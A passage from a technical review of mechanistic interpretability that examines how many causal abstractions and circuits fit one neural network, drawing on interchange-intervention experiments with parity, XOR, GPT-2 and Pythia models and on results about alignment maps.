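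Even when descriptions at several levels of detail are true, an auditor may have a reason to prefer one. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, "the network answered False because the first two objects were 2 apart" wrongly suggests that a distance of 1 would have changed the answer.

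Third, one algorithm may fit in several places. A value computed in an early layer is often still present in later ones, so an alignment with any of these layers can be correct. Parallel copies cause more trouble. Suppose the equality network had two copies of its left group and the next layer used their average. Take (2, 1, 3, 2) as the base, for which the output is True, and (1, 1, 3, 2) as the source. Swapping both copies gives p = 0 and q = 1, so the score is 0.1 and the output becomes False, as "both equalities" predicts. Swapping one copy gives p = 0.5, so the score is 0.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.85 and the output stays True. An auditor who tried each copy separately could conclude that neither matters, although the correct alignment contains both.

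Finally, rivals are abstractions that fit every result so far but disagree about some intervention that nobody has run, so at least one of them is wrong about the network. Relabelled, coarser and relocated abstractions can all be true together, so what matters to an auditor is the number of rivals among the surviving abstractions, not the total number of survivors.

### Eight explanations of one inner unit

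As an illustration, take a network that reads three bits and outputs their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. It has one inner unit, h. We can write a hypothesis about h as three bits, w, which mark the inputs that h has already added up. The rest of the network adds the others:

$$h = w\cdot x \bmod 2,\qquad \text{output} = h + (111-w)\cdot x \bmod 2$$

We write w·x for w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3. Under candidate 110, h holds x1 + x2 and the network adds x3 afterwards. Under 001, h holds x3 and the network adds x1 and x2 afterwards. Under 111, h already holds the whole answer, and under 000 it holds nothing. Every candidate adds x1, x2 and x3 exactly once, so all eight candidates give the right output on all eight inputs, and no behavioural test can rule any of them out.

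An interchange intervention can. Let d mark the positions in which the source s differs from the base b. The swap replaces w·b with w·s and leaves the rest of the base run alone, so candidate w predicts the output

$$w\cdot s+(111-w)\cdot b \;=\; 111\cdot b + w\cdot d \pmod 2$$

The term 111·b is the parity of the base, so the output flips exactly when w·d = 1, that is, when the base and source differ in an odd number of the inputs that h holds. The table traces an audit of a network for which 110 is correct.

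| Base | Source | Difference d | Output | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none yet | – | – | all eight |
| 000 | 100 | 100 | flips | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 011 | 111 | 100 | flips | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 000 | 110 | 110 | unchanged | 110, 111 |
| 000 | 010 | 010 | flips | 110, 111 |
| 000 | 001 | 001 | unchanged | 110 |

Two of the five swaps achieved nothing. One repeated the difference 100 with a new base, and the predictions depend only on the difference. The other used 010, which is the sum of 100 and 110 (mod 2), so its result followed from results already in hand. In general, if D is the set of differences tested, every class has

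$$2^{\,3-\mathrm{rank}\,D}$$

members, where the rank is the number of differences in D that remain after discarding any that are sums of others. An auditor could run every swap with a difference of 000, 100, 010 or 110, which is 32 of the 64 possible swaps, and still have two rivals left. Three well-chosen swaps would have been enough.

The rank also stays low if the auditor always picks a source with the same output as the base, to ensure that any change in the output comes from mixing the two runs. Every difference then has an even number of 1s, so the rank can't exceed 2 and these swaps can't distinguish any candidate from its opposite. For example, 110 and 001 make the same prediction for every such swap, although they differ on all three inputs.

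Random swaps do better here because they soon include enough distinct differences. A wrong candidate matches the network on exactly half of the 64 swaps, so its IIA is 0.5. Three random swaps single out the right candidate with probability 21/64, or about 0.33, and ten do so with probability 0.99. A wrong candidate that failed on only a few swaps would be much harder to rule out.

Extra bases add nothing if one of the eight candidates is right, but they can show that none of them is. Suppose h is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and the rest of the network corrects for this so that the output is still the parity. Swapping in h from 110 flips the output for the base 010, but swapping it in from 100 leaves the output for the base 000 unchanged. The difference is 100 in both cases, so each candidate predicts the same result for both swaps. No candidate fits both results, and the version space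 becomes empty.

No swap can distinguish h from its negation. Under the negated reading, h holds the opposite bit and the rest of the network flips it back, so both readings predict the same output in every run, with or without a swap. Setting h to a chosen activation by hand doesn't distinguish them either, because both readings predict the same output for that activation and differ only in whether they label it 0 or 1. The auditor therefore loses nothing by picking either reading.

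If h has only two activation levels, the auditor can tell what it stands for by observing it, without a swap. The inputs 000 and 110 produce the same level in our network, so h can't stand for x1, for the same reason that the left group of the equality network couldn't hold a copy of the first object. But a real unit can take many values. If h were x1 + 2x2 + 4x3, the auditor could read all three bits from it, and every candidate would have a consistent alignment map. The auditor would then need a swap to find out which of those bits the rest of the network takes from h.

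### The same hypotheses in a trained network

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested very similar candidates on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They fine-tuned it to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. Each of their seven candidates has one inner variable, which holds X, Y, Z, the sum of two of them, or the total. These correspond to the seven parity candidates other than 000.

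Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to look for a separate subspace for each candidate at each layer, with up to 256 dimensions, so several candidates for how a network adds X, Y and Z can be true at once. If the candidates were all about the same activations, one swap could distinguish them, because each predicts a different output. With (1, 1, 1) as the base and (2, 3, 5) as the source, the predicted outputs are 4, 5 and 7 if the variable holds X, Y or Z, 6, 8 and 9 if it holds X + Y, X + Z or Y + Z, and 10 if it holds the total. Up to layer 4, the models for X, Y and Z all had high IIA, which makes sense if the network stores the three numbers separately before it adds them.

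The total fitted perfectly at every layer, and by layer 11 it was the only candidate that still fitted. Its perfect fit is a weak finding because it shows only that some subspace carries everything about the input that affects the output. In the intermediate layers, the best non-trivial candidates were X + Y and Z, but neither fitted exactly. Pîslar and colleagues suspect that X + Y beat the other pairs because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

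They interpret the imperfect middle layers as a sign that the network is in different states for different inputs. They propose a combined model that uses one algorithm for some inputs, another for others, and no inner variable for the rest. It can be more accurate than any single candidate, but a model that explains more of the inputs generally has a lower IIA. A claim that an abstraction fits, or that two abstractions are equivalent, is therefore incomplete without the set of inputs it covers.

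### Inputs that never vary separately

Restricting the inputs can cause a worse problem than an incomplete explanation. Consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first input to an inner unit, and copies that unit to the output. The second input affects neither. Now suppose the two inputs are always equal.

The proposed abstraction is a chain of three variables in which each copies the one before it. The second variable stands for the inner unit and the third for the output. Intuitively, the first variable has to stand for the first input, but aligning it with the second input passes all the same tests. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), both alignments give the correct value for every variable. If the auditor sets the inner unit to 1 during the run on (0, 0), both correctly predict an output of 1, and their predictions for the other interventions on that unit are also correct. So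 the alignment with the second input meets the formal requirement for a causal abstraction, even though the second input is the wrong cause.

By the definition above, the two candidates are equivalent relative to these two inputs and interventions on the inner unit. If we add the input (1, 0), they are no longer equivalent, because the candidate that uses the first input correctly predicts the network's output of 1, while the other predicts 0. This seems right as an account of the evidence, but someone who wants to know the mechanism will still object that the second input was never the cause, even when the two inputs were equal, and that equivalence on a narrow range therefore leaves out something true.

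One reply is to attach the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the abstraction. This prevents false predictions, and explanations of typical cases are often useful even if they fail elsewhere. But the condition only specifies when the predictions are reliable; it doesn't make the second input a cause. Another reply is that every finite test has this weakness, because for any abstraction that fits a network on a finite range of inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on that range and differently outside it. This is true, but it concerns generalisation to new inputs, and the objection was about the mechanism on the inputs already tested.

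The stricter mechanism-level abstraction that Lorenz and Tull propose looks more promising. It requires answers to queries to match and each high-level mechanism to correspond to a piece of the low-level computation. The candidate with the second input should fail, because no part of the network's computation leads from that input to the inner unit. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard. A more practical lesson for real audits is to vary correlated inputs separately wherever the network will accept them. If a loan model has only been run on applicants whose income and postcode vary together, an abstraction that names the postcode may be indistinguishable from one that names income.

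### Equivalence through implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask how to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call a high-level model that abstracts a circuit an interpretation. Its implementations are the circuits it abstracts under some permitted alignment. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

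Exact equality is too much to expect in practice, so they measure a distance. Let S1 and S2 be the two sets of implementations, and let d(F, G) measure how much the activations of F and G differ on the task's inputs. Then

$$d_{\mathrm{interp}}=\max\Big(\sup_{F\in S_1}\inf_{G\in S_2}d(F,G),\ \sup_{G\in S_2}\inf_{F\in S_1}d(F,G)\Big)$$

This is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other. For the parity network, a reading of h and its negation are at distance 0 if the permitted alignments include both labellings. "Both equalities" and "left equality" are not equivalent, because some circuits implement only the smaller algorithm. Two interpretations may also share some implementations without being equivalent. Sun and Toneva link this overlap to Méloux and colleagues' finding that one network can have several explanations.

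Equivalence depends heavily on which alignments are permitted. Sun and Toneva prove that if two networks only need to match at some level of abstraction, then any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent. The proof reduces both networks to a single step from input to output and counts only interventions on the input and output. The definition through predictions likewise makes networks with the same outputs equivalent when I contains no internal interventions.

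To estimate equivalence from two actual networks, they propose an algorithm called Congruity. It repeats the following steps many times.

1. Make variants of both networks by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. Each variant should still implement the same algorithm as its original.
2. Compare the activations of one network with those of its own variant and with those of the other network. Score 1 if its own variant is at least as close, and 0 otherwise.
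3. Do the same starting from the other network, and add the two scores.

Congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s/n is the average total per round. When both networks are always closer to their own variants, the average is 2 and congruity is 0. When each comparison is equally likely to go either way, the average is 1 and congruity is 1. Closeness is how well a linear map of limited size can turn one network's activations into the other's, taking the worse of the two directions.

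The formula can give perfect congruity to two networks whose sets of implementations have nothing in common. Suppose the variants of one network are nearly identical, while those of the other are scattered widely around them. The first network is always closer to its own variant, so it scores 1. A scattered variant may be closer to the tight cluster than to another scattered variant, so the second network scores 0. The formula combines these scores into a congruity of 1. It would be safer to report the two scores separately.

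### What the Congruity experiments found

Sun and Toneva first used a task where they knew the answers. The network receives a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 and has to decide whether each number occurs exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task. Four sort the list and then check it, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of each to preserve its causal structure. The variants had between 2 and 6 layers and very different widths, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

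Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. This is good evidence that the method can detect a shared algorithm despite differences in architecture, at least in networks built to implement known algorithms. The intermediate score also seems reasonable, since the sorting algorithms share their first step, but it means that congruity measures how similar two algorithms are rather than whether they are the same.

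The second experiment used pretrained language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. Other researchers had already found by hand that two sizes of GPT-2 share a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences.

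Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which matches the earlier findings. If this held more widely, an auditor could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. But models in one family also have similar architectures and training data, so their activations might be alike for reasons unrelated to this algorithm. Two of the smaller Pythia models also showed more congruity with GPT-2 than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

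In a third experiment, they compared GPT-2's next-word prediction with its ability to name parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which they had expected to depend mostly on syntax, but no higher for articles and prepositions. The overall score of 0.48 is slightly above the 0.43 between sorting algorithms, but predicting any next token and naming a part of speech are hardly more alike than two ways of sorting and checking a list, so scores from different experiments don't share a common scale.

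### When similar activations are weak evidence

Sun and Toneva also prove how far similarity between activations can reveal equivalence. Write d_repr for the linear dissimilarity between two networks, and κ1 and κ2 for the diameters of the two sets of implementations, meaning the largest distance between two members of a set. Under their assumptions,

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{repr}}-s}{L+1}\;\le\; d_{\mathrm{interp}}\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\mathrm{repr}}+s+2\omega$$

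The term s combines the errors in linearly converting between activations and outputs with the difference between the networks' outputs. L limits how much the activations can change when the circuit changes, and ω is the error in recovering the circuit's state from the activations.

The left side implies that a large difference in activations rules out equivalence, provided that s and L are modest. The right side is less helpful because the bound on the distance between two networks' interpretations is at least κ1 + κ2, even if their activations are identical. The diameters κ1 and κ2 are large when an interpretation leaves out most of the network's detail, as any short explanation does. Low congruity is therefore better evidence that two algorithms differ than high congruity is that they are the same.

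Linear similarity can also fail to match two networks that run the same algorithm. They could store the same variable along curves of different shapes, and no linear map would turn one curve into the other. Sun and Toneva chose linear maps because they take little compute to fit and because many features of language models seem to lie along straight lines. The theory allows more flexible maps, but these can make different algorithms look alike.

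The variants are probably the weakest part of the method. In theory, equivalence concerns every implementation of an algorithm, but the estimation procedure samples only those reachable by altering unimportant parts of one network. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of alterations determines the comparison's level of detail, and that there is little research on how to choose them. Congruity also doesn't identify the algorithm. If an auditor has narrowed a small model's explanation to two rivals and then finds that a larger model is congruent with the small one, both explanations remain possible for the larger model.

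## How many explanations fit one trained network

The parity example started from a list of eight candidates. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and counted every explanation that passed the usual tests. Their main network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. An explanation must specify the logic gates that lead from the inputs to the output and the neurons that compute them.

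### An exhaustive search on XOR

They ran the search in both directions. Starting from circuits, they listed every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They call a circuit perfect if its circuit error is zero. They then interpreted each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for a threshold that splits a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on its parents' values. A valid interpretation assigns a gate to every neuron in the circuit this way. The network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

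Starting from algorithms, the researchers took only two formulas for XOR and tried every way of matching each formula's intermediate gates to groups of neurons. A mapping is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 for every gate. They counted only minimal mappings, which excludes nested duplicates. Both formulas fitted the network, with 159 perfect minimal mappings in total.

The two totals rest on different evidence. A mapping has to predict the results of interchange interventions, while an interpretation only has to fit the activations from the circuit's normal runs. This makes the first total much easier to inflate.

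### What the totals count

Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations in a second XOR network. They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network, which has two neurons in each hidden layer.

The thresholds in the list imply that each hidden neuron has one activation level for two 0s, another for unequal inputs, and a third for two 1s. A binary reading must put its threshold in one of the two gaps between these levels. In the first layer, one gap makes the neuron a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) and the other makes it a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1). Four neurons with two gaps each allow 16 combinations, and six of these keep enough information to produce XOR.

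Each of the six appears in the list four times. In one of them, the four hidden neurons, which we can call a, b, c and d, have these values:

| Inputs | a (NAND) | b (NOR) | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unequal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output could be "not c" or "d and not c", because c and d are never both 0. Similarly, d could be "a or b" or a copy of a. These two choices give four interpretations that assign the same value to every neuron on every input.

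An interchange intervention would distinguish the two readings of the output. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, transplanting only d leaves c and d both 0, so "not c" predicts an output of 1 and "d and not c" predicts 0. The two readings are therefore competing explanations, and the search counted both because it included no such swap.

The 24 entries combine six choices of thresholds with four choices of gates. The six threshold choices all simplify one description in which each neuron has three values, so a search that allowed three-valued variables could have returned that description once instead of six simplifications of it. The four gate choices are at least partly competing explanations, and one more experiment could rule some of them out. The 24 entries therefore don't represent 24 separate mechanisms, though other circuits may behave differently.

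The algorithm-first search also produces duplicates. In the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found 12 perfect mappings across four of them. The four formulas form two pairs that differ only in negated labels. For example, "at least one input is 1, and not both" becomes "neither both nor none". Counting each pair as one formula leaves six mappings. Two of them use a short formula and differ in which first-layer neuron stands for "at least one". The other four use a longer formula that ends with a redundant step.

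In other respects the totals are too low. The circuit-first search matches each gate to a single neuron, so it misses gates that several neurons compute together. In the larger experiments, Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components, although denser circuits have exponentially more interpretations. The 159 mappings come from only two of 56 possible formulas. The totals are therefore lower bounds on the number of explanations that pass the stated tests, but they could far exceed the number that differ in substance.

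### Width, tasks and training

Wider networks have many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The search space grows even faster, from about a thousand subsets of 10 connections at width 2 to about a trillion subsets of 40 connections at width 5.

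Training a network on more tasks has the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width 3 to compute up to six gates in parallel. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, but later changes were not significant. They had expected the fall because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity for each. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper that also uses small networks and Boolean tasks, reports the same two tendencies, with larger hidden layers leading to significantly more equivalent circuits and simpler tasks leading to more redundant ones. Methods that encourage sparse networks, such as penalising large weights, had only a weak association with uniqueness. If that holds for larger models, auditors can't expect developers to make explanations unique by training for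 sparsity.

Better training doesn't leave only one explanation either. When Méloux and colleagues trained to a much lower loss, slightly fewer algorithms fitted, but each still had as many mappings. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Several explanations also fitted untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Training can't have built redundant mechanisms into those networks, which suggests that much of the multiplicity comes from the tests.

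They also tried a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. Because it has 784 inputs, they searched only its last layers, which have 21 connections, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This count doesn't measure how many different algorithms the circuits carry out.

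### Circuits in GPT-2 that hardly overlap

Researchers can push a search to return different circuits for the same task, though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component. The components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word position separately. Gradient descent chose which edges to keep. The loss favoured small subgraphs that perform the task when all other edges are set to zero, and whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. In later searches, an extra penalty discouraged the edges that earlier searches had chosen.

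Their main task is indirect object identification, the one about John, Mary and the drink. The model succeeds if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Two subgraphs with 1,158 and 1,289 edges both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is very small but still about twice what chance would give, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5% to 11%, and all scored above 91%.

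They then ran the search 20 times on the names task. The subgraphs averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Without the penalty, runs that differed only in their random starting points still had just 20 edges in common, so the penalty explains little of the variety.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But the 11 common edges score over 90% by themselves, which suggests that the 20 subgraphs share the part that accounts for most of their performance on this test. Chen and colleagues also found that a chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, scores 86.7%.

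Whether the model needs this chain is less clear. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. Since removing one edge already breaks the chain, the further drop means that at least some of these edges also matter in other ways. When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from the subgraphs they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, and new searches without these edges found no subgraph above 80%. But when they split the task by the order in which the names appear, searches without the three edges again found sparse subgraphs that worked. The edges therefore seem to be replaceable for each order separately, but not for both at once.

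Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, two circuits must have nearly the same effect. With E removable edges, circuits of s edges, contributions no larger than B and a tolerance of δ, this is certain when

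$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}$$

Here D is the number of prompts times the number of output values compared per prompt. The guarantee is weak for realistic tests. The right side of the inequality is at least 2^D. In the simplified graph that the proof uses, a model with GPT-2's 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has 156 removable edges, so the left side is below 2^156 and the inequality can't hold once D reaches 156. The main theorem also assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap and matching contributions exist, and then shows that both preserve the model's answers. The argument that GPT-2 contains many circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

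### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five words, followed by a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and has to predict the target. The rule stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data or from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits per model, using fresh data each time, for a total of 75 circuits. They used ACDC, which goes through the edges and removes each one that hardly affects the output.

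Most of the variation in the circuits' edges had nothing to do with word frequency, although the circuits seemed to specialise by it. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 39% of their combined edges on average, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands. Circuits from the same band also performed about equally well on each other's test data, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

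Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the core shared by all five, and measured how much accuracy improved. The improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the condition the edges came from, so these edges are not specific to that condition. In the four larger models, the edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared core lacked. A replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

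Transfer was sometimes asymmetrical. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. The asymmetry did not appear in the agreement task.

A transfer test is informative only if it can fail, so the test was checked on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model either copies an answer from the prompt or recalls it from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models relied on attention heads for copying and on MLP blocks for recall. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions with the same rule. The method can therefore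 detect two mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, transplanting activations at the last word position from one band to another. In the four larger models the IIA was at least 0.94, and it hardly mattered whether the two inputs came from the same band. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activations may already contain the finished answer. The result therefore shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but they could still have computed it differently.

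### Coarse and fine circuits

The apparent number of circuits also depends on whether researchers count components or edges. Many studies choose edges but then test the circuit with every outgoing edge of each chosen component active. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with a test that keeps only the chosen edges. The core shared by all five conditions scored between 0.51 and 0.99 on the coarser test, depending on the model, and between 0.12 and 0.62 on the stricter one. The coarser test hides the multiplicity because many sets of edges can share the same components, and its scores also reflect edges that nobody selected.

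Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared whole components with individual neurons across six tasks and five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they defined the example's circuit as the 10% of units with the highest gradient-based importance scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. They asked how much of each example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit (consistency), and whether removing a task's own circuit does more damage than removing another task's (specificity).

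| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Each task seems to have one stable circuit of components, but that circuit is largely the same for every task. In one model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task needs. Circuits of neurons are specific but vary from one example to the next. Learned features, which some researchers prefer to neurons as units, behaved much like neurons in the one model that Li and Subramani tried. An auditor who moves to coarser parts may therefore get a unique answer but learn little from it about the behaviour in question.

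They repeated the analysis with a second scoring method. At the component level, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### One circuit with several mechanisms

A count of circuits can also be too low. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed examples of two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the model recalls which object is in which box. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated model. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

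| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is mostly a union of two mechanisms, since 98% of its edges also appear in at least one of the two separate circuits. Its faithfulness does not reveal this, and the circuit looks like an excellent explanation of both tasks.

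The same could happen within what researchers call one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

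These failures are suggestive, but Rai and colleagues tested only one circuit per variant. If each variant has many circuits, as the GPT-2 results imply, a failed transfer shows only that the tested circuit doesn't cover the other variant. Another, equally faithful circuit might cover both. Successful transfers are also inconclusive, since a circuit may include parts of two mechanisms.

As a remedy, they group the examples by which edges matter for each one and then search for a circuit within each group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so for now it is more useful for proposing hypotheses than for counting mechanisms.

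### Real redundancy or loose criteria

One possible reason for all these results is that networks contain several routes to the same answer. Earlier researchers found attention heads in GPT-2 that take over when others are removed, and Chen and colleagues' subgraphs work in isolation. If so, no better method would reduce the explanations to one, because several are true.

The other explanation is that the tests are too lenient and compare circuits in too much detail. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues themselves, who used another search method, Edge Pruning, to compare two definitions of success on the names task. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when a circuit only had to prefer the right name, and 0.340 when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. On a code-documentation task, the overlap rose from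 0.109 to 0.344. The circuits also became larger, but chance overlap between circuits of these sizes would be only about 0.01 and 0.05. A stricter test therefore removes much of the variety, though a good deal remains.

The ablations also count against the idea that the subgraphs are independent routes. Removing the first of the two 100% subgraphs leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%. If the second were a complete spare route in the running model, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the remaining edges interfere with the second subgraph when it is not isolated. The failure is partly by design, because the search rewards subgraphs whose removal breaks the model. Still, a subgraph's success in isolation doesn't show that the model uses it as a separate route.

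Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of variation: instability in the search, several minimal subgraphs for one computation, and several independent pathways in the model. They consider the first two well supported and the third only consistent with their data. They say that establishing the third would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

There is strong evidence, from language models as well as toy networks, that circuits are not unique, but only weak evidence that a typical behaviour has hundreds or thousands of separate mechanisms. Many of the counted explanations are relabelled, coarser or relocated versions of one another, and others are competing explanations that nobody has yet tried to tell apart. Merging similar circuits will not always give the right number either, because behaviours that look like one task may involve more than one mechanism.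 This evidence does not settle whether an auditor needs a unique explanation.

### Why exhaustive counting does not scale

GPT-2's graph has 32,500 edges, which form 2^32,500 subsets, a number with almost 10,000 digits. Large classes can still be counted, and Clique-Picking does this for causal graphs by splitting a class into independent parts. The set of perfect circuits doesn't generally split this way, since the effect of removing one edge can depend on every other edge.

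Complexity theory also gives reason for pessimism. Méloux and colleagues cite 2024 work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, which found that many circuit discovery problems are computationally intractable. Even checking one circuit can be hard. A neural network can encode any logical formula, with its neurons acting as gates. A proposed circuit that always outputs 0 matches such a network on every input exactly when no input makes the formula true, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to decide this for all formulas. The XOR networks are easy to check because two binary inputs give only four cases. For a language model, researchers test the circuit on a sample of prompts instead, so they can show that it is faithful only on that sample.

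These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. In practice, researchers rely on heuristics that return one circuit per run. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to find their 75 circuits, or roughly ten each. Repeated runs find several circuits, but these can't be treated as a uniform sample because nobody knows how likely a search is to find any particular circuit. An auditor who gets the same circuit five times therefore can't conclude that it is the only one.

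## How the choice of alignment map sets the size of the class

The XOR searches found thousands of explanations even though they used simple thresholds to translate activations into values. Allowing more complicated maps as well can add explanations but not remove any, because an algorithm that fits under a simple map still fits. Sutter and colleagues proved that if an auditor may use any invertible map, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

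### From single neurons to arbitrary maps

The alignment map's change of coordinates must be invertible so that the experimenter can turn the result of a swap back into activations. Sutter and colleagues compare three families of maps, each corresponding to an assumption about how networks store information.

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are. It suits networks that store each concept in its own neurons.
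- Linear maps rotate or reflect the activations, as distributed alignment search does. They suit networks that store each concept in a linear subspace, which is the linear representation hypothesis.
- Non-linear maps can also bend and fold the space, so they can pick out a concept stored in almost any form.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) relies on the fact that an abstraction of a network carries over to any invertible recoding of that network. Any reason to prefer one set of coordinates must therefore come from outside the definition of causal abstraction.

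### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

The two-neuron AND network is small enough to show how the proof works. It outputs True if its activations h1 and h2 add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. One direction in its hidden layer stores the first input, so the algorithm "copy x1, then check that the copy and x2 are both 1" fits it perfectly.

Another, stranger algorithm first computes D, which is True if the two inputs differ, and then outputs True if x1 is 1 and D is False. This also computes AND, and we can make it fit the network even though nothing in the network compares the inputs.

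1. Give each of the four activation vectors that the network produces a code with two coordinates: (1, 1) for the input 00, (2, 2) for 01, (3, 3) for 10 and (4, 4) for 11. Either coordinate alone now identifies the input.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for D, with 2 and 3 meaning True and 1 and 4 meaning False. The second coordinate stands for nothing but still carries x1.
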